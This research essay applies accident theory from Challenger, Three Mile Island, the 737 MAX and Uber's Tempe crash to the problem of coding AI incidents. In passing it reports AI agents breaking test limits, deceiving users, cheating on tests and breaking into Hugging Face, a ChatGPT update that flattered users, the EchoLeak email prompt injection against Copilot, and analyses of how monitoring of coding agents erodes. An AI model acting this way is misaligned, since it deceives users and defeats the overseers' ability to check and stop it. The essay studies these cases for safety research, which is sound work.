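Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others doubted that such accidents were inevitable. They studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and other dangerous operations with good safety records, which they called *high-reliability organizations*. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarizes the habits they found. These organizations study every near miss, and they treat a long run without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough, whereas NASA took it as reassurance. They keep a few people watching the operation as a whole, practice improvising, and let anyone halt the work. Power passes to whoever has the relevant expertise, so an organization can centralize its goals and still decentralize its decisions, a combination Perrow had thought very difficult.

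Dulac and colleagues reply that the researchers picked the wrong systems. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone a landing. The researchers themselves reported that people in these organizations knew almost everything technical about their work, so the systems were not complex in Perrow's sense. The shuttle, by contrast, had a little over 4,000 components in its most critical category, and at any time it was flying with more than 3,000 waivers for them.

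The political scientist Scott Sagan made the most direct comparison of the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), testing which better explained accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. In one episode, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and rang as an order to take off. Pilots headed for the runway in fighters armed with nuclear missiles, but an officer stopped them before they took off.

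Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Perrow was a party to the dispute, but the cases fit his theory well, because safety devices helped to cause some of them. Sagan's other reason for pessimism was that the organizations had often failed to learn from accidents, partly because groups within them had their own interests to protect. A defender of the high-reliability school can answer that no American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and that the officer on the runway was a safeguard that worked. Near misses alone can't settle the dispute, because each one involves both a failure and a recovery.

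### Barriers and the causes they share

The British psychologist James Reason offered the best-known picture of how failures combine. He compared an organization's several protective barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move over time. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Some holes come from mistakes by people at the scene. Others are "latent conditions", such as poor training or a bad design, and may have been there for years. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) reports that the model took about ten years to develop and that John Wreathall directly influenced it, at a time when Reason, Perrow and Turner were part of the same debates.

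Suppose a system has three barriers, each of which fails 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, all three fail 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 of the time, so 1 dangerous event in 1,000 gets through. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a power cut or a wrong belief among the staff, also disables all three at once 1 time in 50. The share that gets through is then 1/50 + (49/50 × 1/1,000), or about 21 in 1,000. The table shows results for a few variations, per 10,000 dangerous events.

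| Barriers | Shared cause | Events that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 50 | 210 |
| 4 | 1 in 50 | 201 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 110 |

The shared cause is responsible for about 95 percent of the accidents in the second row. Adding a fourth barrier would hardly reduce the number of accidents, but halving the frequency of the shared cause would nearly halve it. The shared cause is also hard to find by testing each barrier separately, because each would fail about 12 times in 100, which looks close enough to 10. Multiplying the three failure rates would give an estimate of 16 accidents per 10,000 events, when the true figure is 210.

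At Three Mile Island, the emergency water system and most of the alarms depended on the same few people, who had to keep the water running and respond to the alarms. When they misjudged the water level, several barriers failed together. Kroll and colleagues argue that multiplying the failure probabilities of components gives organizations a false sense of control, especially when a component's manufacturer supplied the figure. They also criticize the Swiss cheese model for treating failure as random. That criticism is fair when applied to multiplying probabilities, but less fair to Reason's model, in which latent conditions can open holes in several slices at once.

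### Why the barriers wear down together

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, explained why gaps in safety defenses tend to grow. He pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries. The organization goes broke if work crosses the first, and the workload becomes unbearable if it crosses the second. Managers push people away from the first boundary, and people move away from the second by looking for easier ways to work. Both pressures move the work toward the third boundary, where accidents happen. People can usually feel the cost and the effort, but they may not know where the safety boundary is until they cross it.

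One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in March 1987, killing 193 people. It had left port with its bow doors open. The man who should have closed them was asleep, the officer who should have checked them had gone to his post on the bridge for departure, and the captain assumed they were shut because nobody had reported a problem. Captains had asked the company for a light to show whether the doors were shut, but managers had refused. Each person was coping with local demands, and nobody was in a position to see how their habits combined.

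Drift differs from the O-ring story, in which a known departure went through formal review. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who developed Rasmussen's idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011), stressed that the steps are small and that the institutions meant to stop the drift can end up approving it. Alaska Airlines mechanics once greased a crucial screw in the tail of the airline's MD-80 jets every few hundred flight hours. The airline lengthened the interval in stages to about 2,550 hours, and the regulator accepted the changes. In January 2000 the worn screw failed on Flight 261 and 88 people died. Each new interval was only modestly longer than the last, and the aircraft had flown safely in between.

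Drift may also help to reconcile Perrow with his critics. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) relays an argument by Shrivastava and others that the two schools were describing different periods in an organization's life. High-reliability theory describes the early period well, while good habits hold. Then local practice moves away from written procedure, which the organizational scholar Scott Snook called "practical drift". This does little harm until an emergency or an unusual mission requires everyone to work closely together again. By then, people have lost the habit and no longer understand the system. Snook studied a 1994 case in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. The argument is plausible but difficult to test, because almost any safe organization could be in the early period and almost any accident could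 belong to the later one.

### Accidents with nothing broken

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and one of Perrow's critics above, objects to the idea of a chain of failures. An investigator who works backwards from a crash has to stop somewhere, and often stops at a broken part or a person who made a mistake. But an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers intended. A standard example is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they probably jolted sensors meant to detect the ground. The software would then have taken the signal for a landing, as its specification allowed, and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 meters up.

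Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. A *controller*, which may be a pilot, a manager, a regulator or a computer, gives commands to keep a process within safe limits. It relies on feedback and on a *process model*, which is its picture of the state of the process. An accident becomes likely when that picture is wrong, when feedback is missing or late, or when nobody has the authority to act. At Three Mile Island, the indicator light showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's actual position, so the operators acted sensibly on a false picture.

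Small failures can combine as early as the design stage, as they did in the Boeing 737 MAX. Larger engines had changed the way the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail when it sensed that the nose was too high. An early version worked only at high speed and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act repeatedly. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the nose to the airflow, but MCAS read only one on each flight.

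According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new system, MCAS. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well on a military tanker, but the two systems differed in important ways, and nobody explained the differences to the airline pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees, and key FAA officials did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become.

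On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX caused MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew switched off the motor that moved the horizontal stabilizer and landed safely, but their notes for the mechanics left out most of what had happened. The next morning, the aircraft took off with another crew and crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

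The case only partly illustrates Leveson's point, because MCAS received false sensor readings in both crashes. But a bad sensor is a routine fault that an aircraft should survive. It led to disaster on the Lion Air flight because three controllers each had a false picture. The software relied on one sensor for the angle of the nose, the pilots didn't know the software existed, and regulators had an outdated idea of what it could do. A coder who looked only for broken parts would record the sensor and miss the other problems. Some of those may also belong under warning suppression, depending on what people at Boeing knew when they dealt with the regulator.

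### What hazard analysts found in AI companies

Leveson's method for finding such problems before an accident is called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process. For every command on the map, they ask whether it could be dangerous not to give it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case might arise.

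*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies this method to an existing proposal for arguing that a company could safely use an AI agent in its own research. At the time, the only methods AI companies described for identifying hazards were workshops, discussions and forecasts by experts. The analysis found several human and organizational problems. In one scenario, staff detect a serious incident but delay shutting the system down because an important project is under competitive pressure, and the security team has no authority to insist. In another, a safety command fails and nobody finds out because, as with the light at Three Mile Island, nothing in the system checks that the command took effect.

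This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of methods would be. The original proposal was not meant to be exhaustive, and no second team spent the same time looking for hazards without STPA. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same things. The best practical result he cites comes from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Google estimated that fixing them in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

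In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) turned the approach into a set of prompts for people who run systems containing AI. They stress that an AI can both be controlled and control something else, and that harm can follow even when every component behaves as intended. Their framework covers a simple control loop during operation, but does not fully cover groups of agents or systems that change their own training.

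*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these studies. It examines a hypothetical but typical leading AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code, and reconstructs the company's safeguards from public documents. It looks for ways people might lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time. Besides STPA, it uses two related methods, one for finding gaps in a company's published plans and one for tracing how ordinary variations in work can add up.

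The published plans named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could cut it back. They also described the power to pause or restrict a model without saying who held it. Monitoring systems reviewed the agent's work only after a session ended, so a warning could come after the code was already in use. Carlucci and colleagues argue that testing the model alone would not reveal these problems, because they are in the organization around it.

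They found that barriers that look separate can come to share a cause of failure, which bears directly on the barrier calculation. The same policies determine what the agent may access, how carefully people review its code and what sets off an alarm. Over months, staff may grant exceptions, drop monitoring rules that never catch anything and leave the review process unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision can be reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken the safeguards together, much as Rasmussen would have expected. The analysis assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, and a capable agent that did try would raise a further problem.

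Carlucci and colleagues did not observe any of this happening. They had no operational data, and language models suggested some of the candidate scenarios. They say that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different map. They declined to rank the dangers because the figures needed to estimate their likelihood are not public.

### Signs of a cascade

A coder should look for the following signs in a record. As with drift and suppression, they are derived from the theories and cases above:

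- *Two or more failures.* The record describes at least two distinct failures, in different parts of the system. A part here can be a machine, a person, a procedure or an organization.
- *A causal link.* Evidence shows that one failure brought about the next or made it worse. It is not enough that they happened on the same day.
- *Little time or slack.* The steps followed one another faster than anyone could reasonably have understood and stopped them, or there was no way to pause.
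- *A false picture.* Someone who could have intervened had missing, late or misleading information and acted on it.
- *A defeated barrier.* A named safeguard was in place and failed, or made matters worse. If one cause defeated several, the coder should record that cause.

A cascade requires the first two signs. The third indicates tight coupling and the fourth often accompanies complexity, and both help explain why nobody stopped the sequence. The coder should note separately whether any part broke, so that the count still includes accidents of the kind Leveson describes, in which nothing broke.

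In the San Antonio BlueCruise crash, the cruise control, the emergency braking and the driver-monitoring camera all failed to prevent the collision, but on the available evidence none of them caused another to fail. That looks like the aligned holes in Reason's Swiss cheese model, or like several inadequate controls of the kind Leveson describes. It is not a cascading failure, which requires one failure to cause another. This is an interpretation of the NTSB's findings, and the agency does not use these categories.

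Coders will find it much harder to judge whether anyone could have foreseen the combination, because it seems obvious afterwards. Perrow describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe shortly before a toxic release in 1985. When they returned after the release, they found "an accident waiting to happen". Coders should therefore judge foresight only from documents written before the event.

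The size of the harm is also a poor guide. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the country over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None of them was, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favorable. The record of a cascade that hurt nobody, if one exists, can contain the same sequence of failures as the record of one that killed thousands.

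## What would count as a fit, and can the databases show one?

Anyone who searches an accident report for ignored warnings will find some. Probably every large organization ignores a few warnings each year, and most never have a disaster, so finding the pieces of a template in a case proves little. A convincing fit would have to meet four conditions, which follow from the weaknesses of the studies of drift and concealment described earlier:

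- *Stages fixed in advance.* The researcher writes down the stages and their signs before reading the cases, and does not adjust them afterwards.
- *The right order.* The evidence places each stage before the next, with dates if possible.
- *Agreement.* People who code the same cases independently find the same stages.
- *Contrast.* The stages are rarer in comparable cases that ended well.

The first condition rules out the cases that a template came from, such as Challenger for Vaughan's five steps. It also prevents a researcher who cannot find a waiver from counting silence in a meeting instead. Order matters because a cause must come before its effect. If a manager hid a warning only after the harm, the record may contain every sign of suppression, but the hiding cannot have helped cause the accident.

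A researcher can check stages and order in a single well-documented case. To check agreement and contrast, the researcher needs a collection of cases, including some without an accident.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people separately read 100 incidents and mark whether each one shows normalization of deviance. They give the same answer for 90 of them:

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent |
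|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: present** | 2 | 5 |
| **Coder A: absent** | 5 | 88 |

Nearly all of the 90 percent agreement comes from incidents in which neither coder saw drift. At least one coder saw drift in 12 incidents, and both saw it in only 2 of those.

*Cohen's kappa* is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder marked drift as present in 7 percent of the incidents. If they had assigned those marks at random, both would have marked it present in 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 of the incidents and absent in 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649, for a chance agreement of 0.8698. They agreed on 90 percent of the incidents, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) ÷ (1 − 0.8698), or about 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each coder had found drift in half of the incidents, the same 90 percent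 agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

Coders of AI incidents can agree well when the question is fairly easy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied failures between people and AI agents. Two of them independently screened 50 incidents, deciding whether each belonged in the study and, if not, which of three exclusion rules applied, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.85. It is harder to judge whether a manager had come to accept a risk, because that depends on what the manager believed at the time.

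The answer "cannot be determined" can also inflate agreement. If two coders both find that 95 of 100 entries have too little detail to judge, they will agree nearly all the time but learn almost nothing about drift. A study should therefore report agreement separately for the entries that both coders thought they could judge.

### Knowing how it ended

Coders can also agree because they share a bias, such as *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. He gave some students no outcome and told each of the others that one of the four had happened, varying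 which one.

Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance, while those who thought the British had won put it at well over half. The supposed outcome also changed which facts in the account the students considered relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the effect remained.

People's memories of their own forecasts are unreliable too. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. An engineer who tells an investigator "I always thought this would fail" may sincerely misremember, so a memo dated before the failure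 is better evidence.

A coder who knows that someone died will probably read earlier complaints as warnings, and telling the coder to ignore the death will not help much. It would be better to hide the outcome. Coders could receive only documents written before the event, mixed with similar documents from projects that ended well, and mark the stages before learning which projects failed. AI incident databases are poorly suited to this because an entry's title usually names the harm and most of the news reports were written after it.

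### The flights that came back undamaged

The Challenger data show that a collection of failures can mislead. The joints between the booster segments, one of which failed on Challenger, had shown O-ring damage on seven earlier flights. (The count of 14 missions given earlier also includes damage in the nozzle joints.) The joints were at 63°F or colder for four of the seven launches and at 70°F or warmer for the other three. The presidential commission later pointed out that temperature did not seem to matter much when only those flights were considered.

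The pattern appears once the undamaged flights are added:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

The four coldest flights all had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the seven damaged flights would have been about 1 in 250.

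The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analyzed these 23 flights in 1989. They estimated that a launch at 31°F, the temperature on the morning of the disaster, carried at least a 13 percent risk of a catastrophic failure in one of these joints. Waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2 percent. The 13 percent figure is uncertain because the model had to extrapolate to 31°F, which was 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch. The statisticians also had an advantage over the engineers because they already knew to study temperature.

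AI incident databases mostly record cases where something went wrong, so they can show how common a sign is before incidents but not how common it is in similar projects without one. A researcher needs both rates to calculate the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often a sign appears before accidents than in comparable cases without one. Suppose a researcher finds production pressure in 18 of 20 AI incidents. If 16 of 20 similar projects without an incident were also under pressure, the ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, and pressure would be almost useless as a warning. If only 6 of those 20 projects were under pressure, the ratio would be 3.

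Comparison cases are hard to find because nobody investigates a project that went well. Barkett and colleagues chose their disasters because the records were unusually full, and they say intact organizations withhold such records. They accept that these cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. An AI company whose product has never hurt anyone has little reason to publish the exceptions it made to its safety rules.

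### What the collections contain

The AI Incident Database, which includes alleged harms and near harms, held 1,505 incidents on June 17, 2026, according to Wang and colleagues. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly every entry has a title, a description, a date, an alleged deployer, the people harmed and the system involved. None of these fields records causes, and the causal labels are optional and missing from most entries.

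The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is larger, with 2,249 entries on the same day. Its editors compile it by hand from public sources and accept submissions from the public. It covers algorithms and automation in general, and includes controversies and events that only have the potential to cause harm. Entries have labels for the type of risk and harm, the sector, the system and how it was governed, but AIAAIC does not require an explanation of how the failure happened.

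Wang and colleagues compared the entries with "agent" in the title, 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, and found only six incidents in both. They also tested their search for incidents involving agents by reading 280 of the entries it had excluded, and 23 were relevant. At that rate, the search found 695 incidents and missed roughly 230. All 23 fitted the types of failure they had already identified, which supports their categories. But reading a whole database, or a random sample of it, would be a better way to measure how common a template is than searching for keywords.

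The OECD's largely automated monitor labels each event by type of harm, severity, people affected and location. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds new labels to incidents from the AI Incident Database. In March 2026 it covered 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports. The tracker and the database rest on the same reports, so agreement between them does not independently confirm that an incident happened.

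Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, paid more attention to causes. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, academic demonstrations, court records and existing incident databases. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needed a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event. For each event, they recorded whether the agent itself acted, how much autonomy and which tools it had, and what set off the failure.

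Those fields would help a coder looking for a cascade. But a defeated safeguard is one sign of a cascade, and Kumar and colleagues left safeguard performance out of their statistics because the sources described it too poorly. They also report no kappa. One person made or settled the first set of labels, and a second reviewer could see those labels while checking them.

The registry also gives a clear example of the O-ring problem. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 54 percent of those involving fully autonomous systems and only 8 percent of those involving assistants. This gap reflects how the events came to light as well as any effect of autonomy. Across the whole registry, 285 records came from researchers who reported a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and only 5 of these involved real harm. The other 202 were attacks, attempted attacks and unprovoked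 failures, and 179 of them involved real harm. This second group makes up a larger share of the records for autonomous systems than of those for assistants. Kumar and colleagues warn that their figures describe what people disclosed, not how often agents fail.

The smallest collection has the most detailed evidence about what agents did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe its models' abilities and risks, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR left out incidents from tests designed to provoke misbehavior.

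METR scored each incident on two scales defined in its *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended limits, for example by breaking out of a closed test environment. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both, and in 5 the agent's actions could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased their logs.

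These figures are not rates either, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It relied mostly on what companies chose to publish, and it says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Many of the 44 cases happened in testing and harmed nobody, so they are probably hazards under the OECD's definitions.

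Unlike the other collections, METR's tests can provide both runs in which an agent cheats and runs of the same task in which it does not. A researcher could compare these runs to see which early steps are more common before cheating. This comparison would meet the contrast condition for sequences in an agent's behavior, but it would not show whether a company's staff had grown used to the cheating.

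### What the causal labels add

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues see some value in having several, since different schemes answer different questions. But in July 2026 they found that no scheme covers the whole database, so nobody can yet use the labels to count causes across it.

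*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents Goals, Methods and Failures, a scheme designed for incidents whose causes outsiders don't know. A coder first identifies the system's goal from news reports, which is usually easy. The coder then uses earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, such as translation, along with expert knowledge, to infer which technology the system probably used. Next, the coder infers the likely technical failure from incidents with the same goal and technology. The coder marks each label "known" or "potential" and includes the passage that supports it.

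Pittaras and McGregor tried this on 41 incidents, about 12 percent of the database at the time, and assigned each an average of almost four technical causes. Across the whole scheme, slightly more than half of the labels were only "potential". The method is a sensible way to use expert knowledge but a poor test of whether failures recur, because a coder who infers the cause of a new incident partly from the labels on old ones will tend to give it similar labels.

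The MIT causal taxonomy classifies harms by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they happened before or after deployment. The San Antonio BlueCruise crash and the Mountain View Tesla crash would probably both count as unintentional harms caused by an AI after deployment. Such broad categories are easy to apply to many incidents, but they do not record the sequence of events. A scheme of six harm mechanisms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has the same limitation.

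Fault trees show how causes combine. An analyst starts with the harm and works backwards, marking at each level whether one cause was enough or several had to occur together. Mylius, who applied STPA to AI companies, has also used language models to draft such trees for AI incidents. Machine drafting could make it practical to cover a whole database, but a model working from a short news story may fill the gaps with plausible causes that appear nowhere in the evidence. A coder would need to check every branch against a source, and many of those that failed would be about what managers knew.

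Ezell and colleagues connect each kind of cause with the evidence needed to establish it. Their three categories are:

| Category | Examples | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **System factors** | Flawed training data or feedback; a bad standing instruction from the developer; faulty code around the model | System documentation, records of changes, logs from the surrounding code |
| **Contextual factors** | An unclear task; access to more tools than the job needs; hidden instructions in an email | User's instructions, outside material the agent read, records of its tools |
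| **Cognitive errors** | Missing or misreading information; choosing badly; carrying out a good plan badly | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

"Cognitive" here describes observable mistakes and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. An agent's written reasoning can be revealing. For example, OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on a test before they cheated. But the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

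Ezell and colleagues apply the categories to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private information. Public notices described the attack, and Microsoft fixed the weakness. But outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or had distinguished them and followed the attacker's anyway. To find out, they would have needed logs, the model's reasoning and documentation of the software's defenses.

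Some of that evidence does not last. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Aberfan's incubation period lasted years, so default logs would cover only the end of a similar one.

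The scheme is also narrower than the aviation method that inspired it. The aviation method has separate levels for an organization's practices and for poor supervision, where drift and suppression would usually appear. Ezell and colleagues can record a missing safeguard but have no category for a manager who knew it was missing and approved the launch.

### Which signs would an entry show?

The table below compares the signs from the previous two sections with what a typical database entry is likely to reveal. The ratings are judgments based on the fields and sources described above, not on a count of entries.

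| Template | Sign | In a typical entry? | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drift** | Prior standard | Sometimes, if the company had published it | Design documents, internal policies |
| | Repetition | Sometimes, across several entries | Internal incident logs |
| | Knowledge | Rarely | Messages, bug reports |
| | Acceptance | Almost never | Waivers, minutes, closed reports |
| | Moving baseline | Almost never | Successive safety reviews |
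| **Suppression** | Specific warning | Sometimes, through a lawsuit or whistleblower | Memos, complaints |
| | Person who had it | Rarely | Distribution lists, testimony |
| | Act | Rarely | Edited drafts, personnel records |
| | Awareness | Almost never | Private messages, testimony |
| | Blocked recipient | Rarely | Interviews with those who decided |
| **Cascade** | Two or more failures | Sometimes | System logs |
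| | Causal link | Sometimes asserted, seldom shown | System logs, attempts to reproduce the failure |
| | Little time or slack | Rarely | Timestamps |
| | False picture | Sometimes, for the user | Screens, alerts, the model's reasoning |
| | Defeated barrier | Sometimes | Test results, alarm records |

Cascades should be the easiest of the three to recognize, because journalists usually describe the event itself and sometimes explain how it spread. The evidence for drift and suppression is mostly in companies' internal documents. A waiver may have existed even if a news story doesn't mention one, so anyone coding the whole AI Incident Database for drift would probably have to mark most incidents "cannot be determined".

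Repetition is also a problem because databases don't agree on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or several. The Agent Incident Registry merges a campaign of attacks into one record, while another database might split it into several. A coder could therefore find repetition or miss it because of how an editor grouped the events.

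The entries with enough detail are also unusual. They tend to involve a death, a lawsuit or an official investigation, so people examined them closely and may have found ignored warnings that nobody would otherwise have looked for. Even if drift is common among the well-documented incidents, it may be rare among the rest.

New reporting laws will fill only some of these gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but defines them mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no harm follows. Neither law covers the small, ordinary exceptions and closed reports that make up drift. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving technical logs after an incident, along with documented safeguards, lists of the assumptions behind risk judgments, and records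 of who could approve a decision or escalate a concern.

### The access investigators would need

AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. Later that month, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate serious misbehavior by agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the questions such an investigation should answer. Some are about what happened: which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived anyone or worked together. Others are about why it happened, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

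To answer them, METR wants outside researchers to be able to:

- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations;
- see complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked;
- interview staff;
- search the training data automatically, for instance to learn how often similar behavior occurred during training.

In the most thorough investigations, researchers would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behavior changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

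This access would help most in identifying cascades. Timestamped transcripts would show which failure led to which, and reproducing the behavior would test whether the link was real. But the proposal concentrates on the model and what METR calls its "motives". To find drift, investigators would also need to know whether staff had seen milder versions of the behavior, who had decided that work could continue, and what reasons they gave. Interviews could cover those questions, but after a serious incident they would be open to the hindsight bias that Fischhoff found. Minutes, messages and earlier safety reviews would be better evidence, but they are not among the kinds of access that The Decoder lists.

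Investigators would also need a right to obtain evidence. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, but two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face breach. As far as they knew, the only outsiders who had examined the breach did so with OpenAI's consent.

METR has been candid about the limits of investigating companies with their consent. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and private information. The companies could not veto the report as a whole, but each could remove or anonymize its own private information, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Each company could also withdraw without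 public notice at any time before it approved the release of its private information. A company that had suppressed a warning could therefore have withdrawn before the public learned of the warning.

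## Do the templates fit earlier AI incidents that were properly investigated?

A few earlier AI incidents are documented in much more detail than a database entry provides. The NTSB spent 20 months investigating a fatal crash involving an Uber test car. An Australian royal commission obtained more than 958,000 documents about Robodebt, a welfare scheme. A law firm read the internal messages of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. In 2025 OpenAI published its own account of a ChatGPT update that flattered users. All four events also appear in public incident databases.

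The coding below uses the signs of drift and warning suppression listed earlier. It is an interpretation, since none of the investigators used those lists. A single coder who knew how each case ended did the coding, so hindsight may have affected it, and nobody has measured whether a second coder would agree. "No" means the evidence counts against a sign, and "cannot be determined" means the record does not address it.

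### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

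- *5.6 seconds before impact.* The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle.
- *5.2 to 2.7 seconds.* The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object.
- *2.6 seconds.* The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane.
- *1.5 seconds.* She became "other" again, now partly in the car's path, and the system planned to steer around her.
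- *1.2 seconds.* She was a bicycle again and directly ahead, too close to steer around. The system recognized an emergency and held back its brakes for one second.
- *0.2 seconds.* The system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.
- *0.02 seconds.* The operator turned the wheel. The car was traveling at 39 mph.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's trainers prepared operators for jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash.

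Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar might have interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, a car using the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

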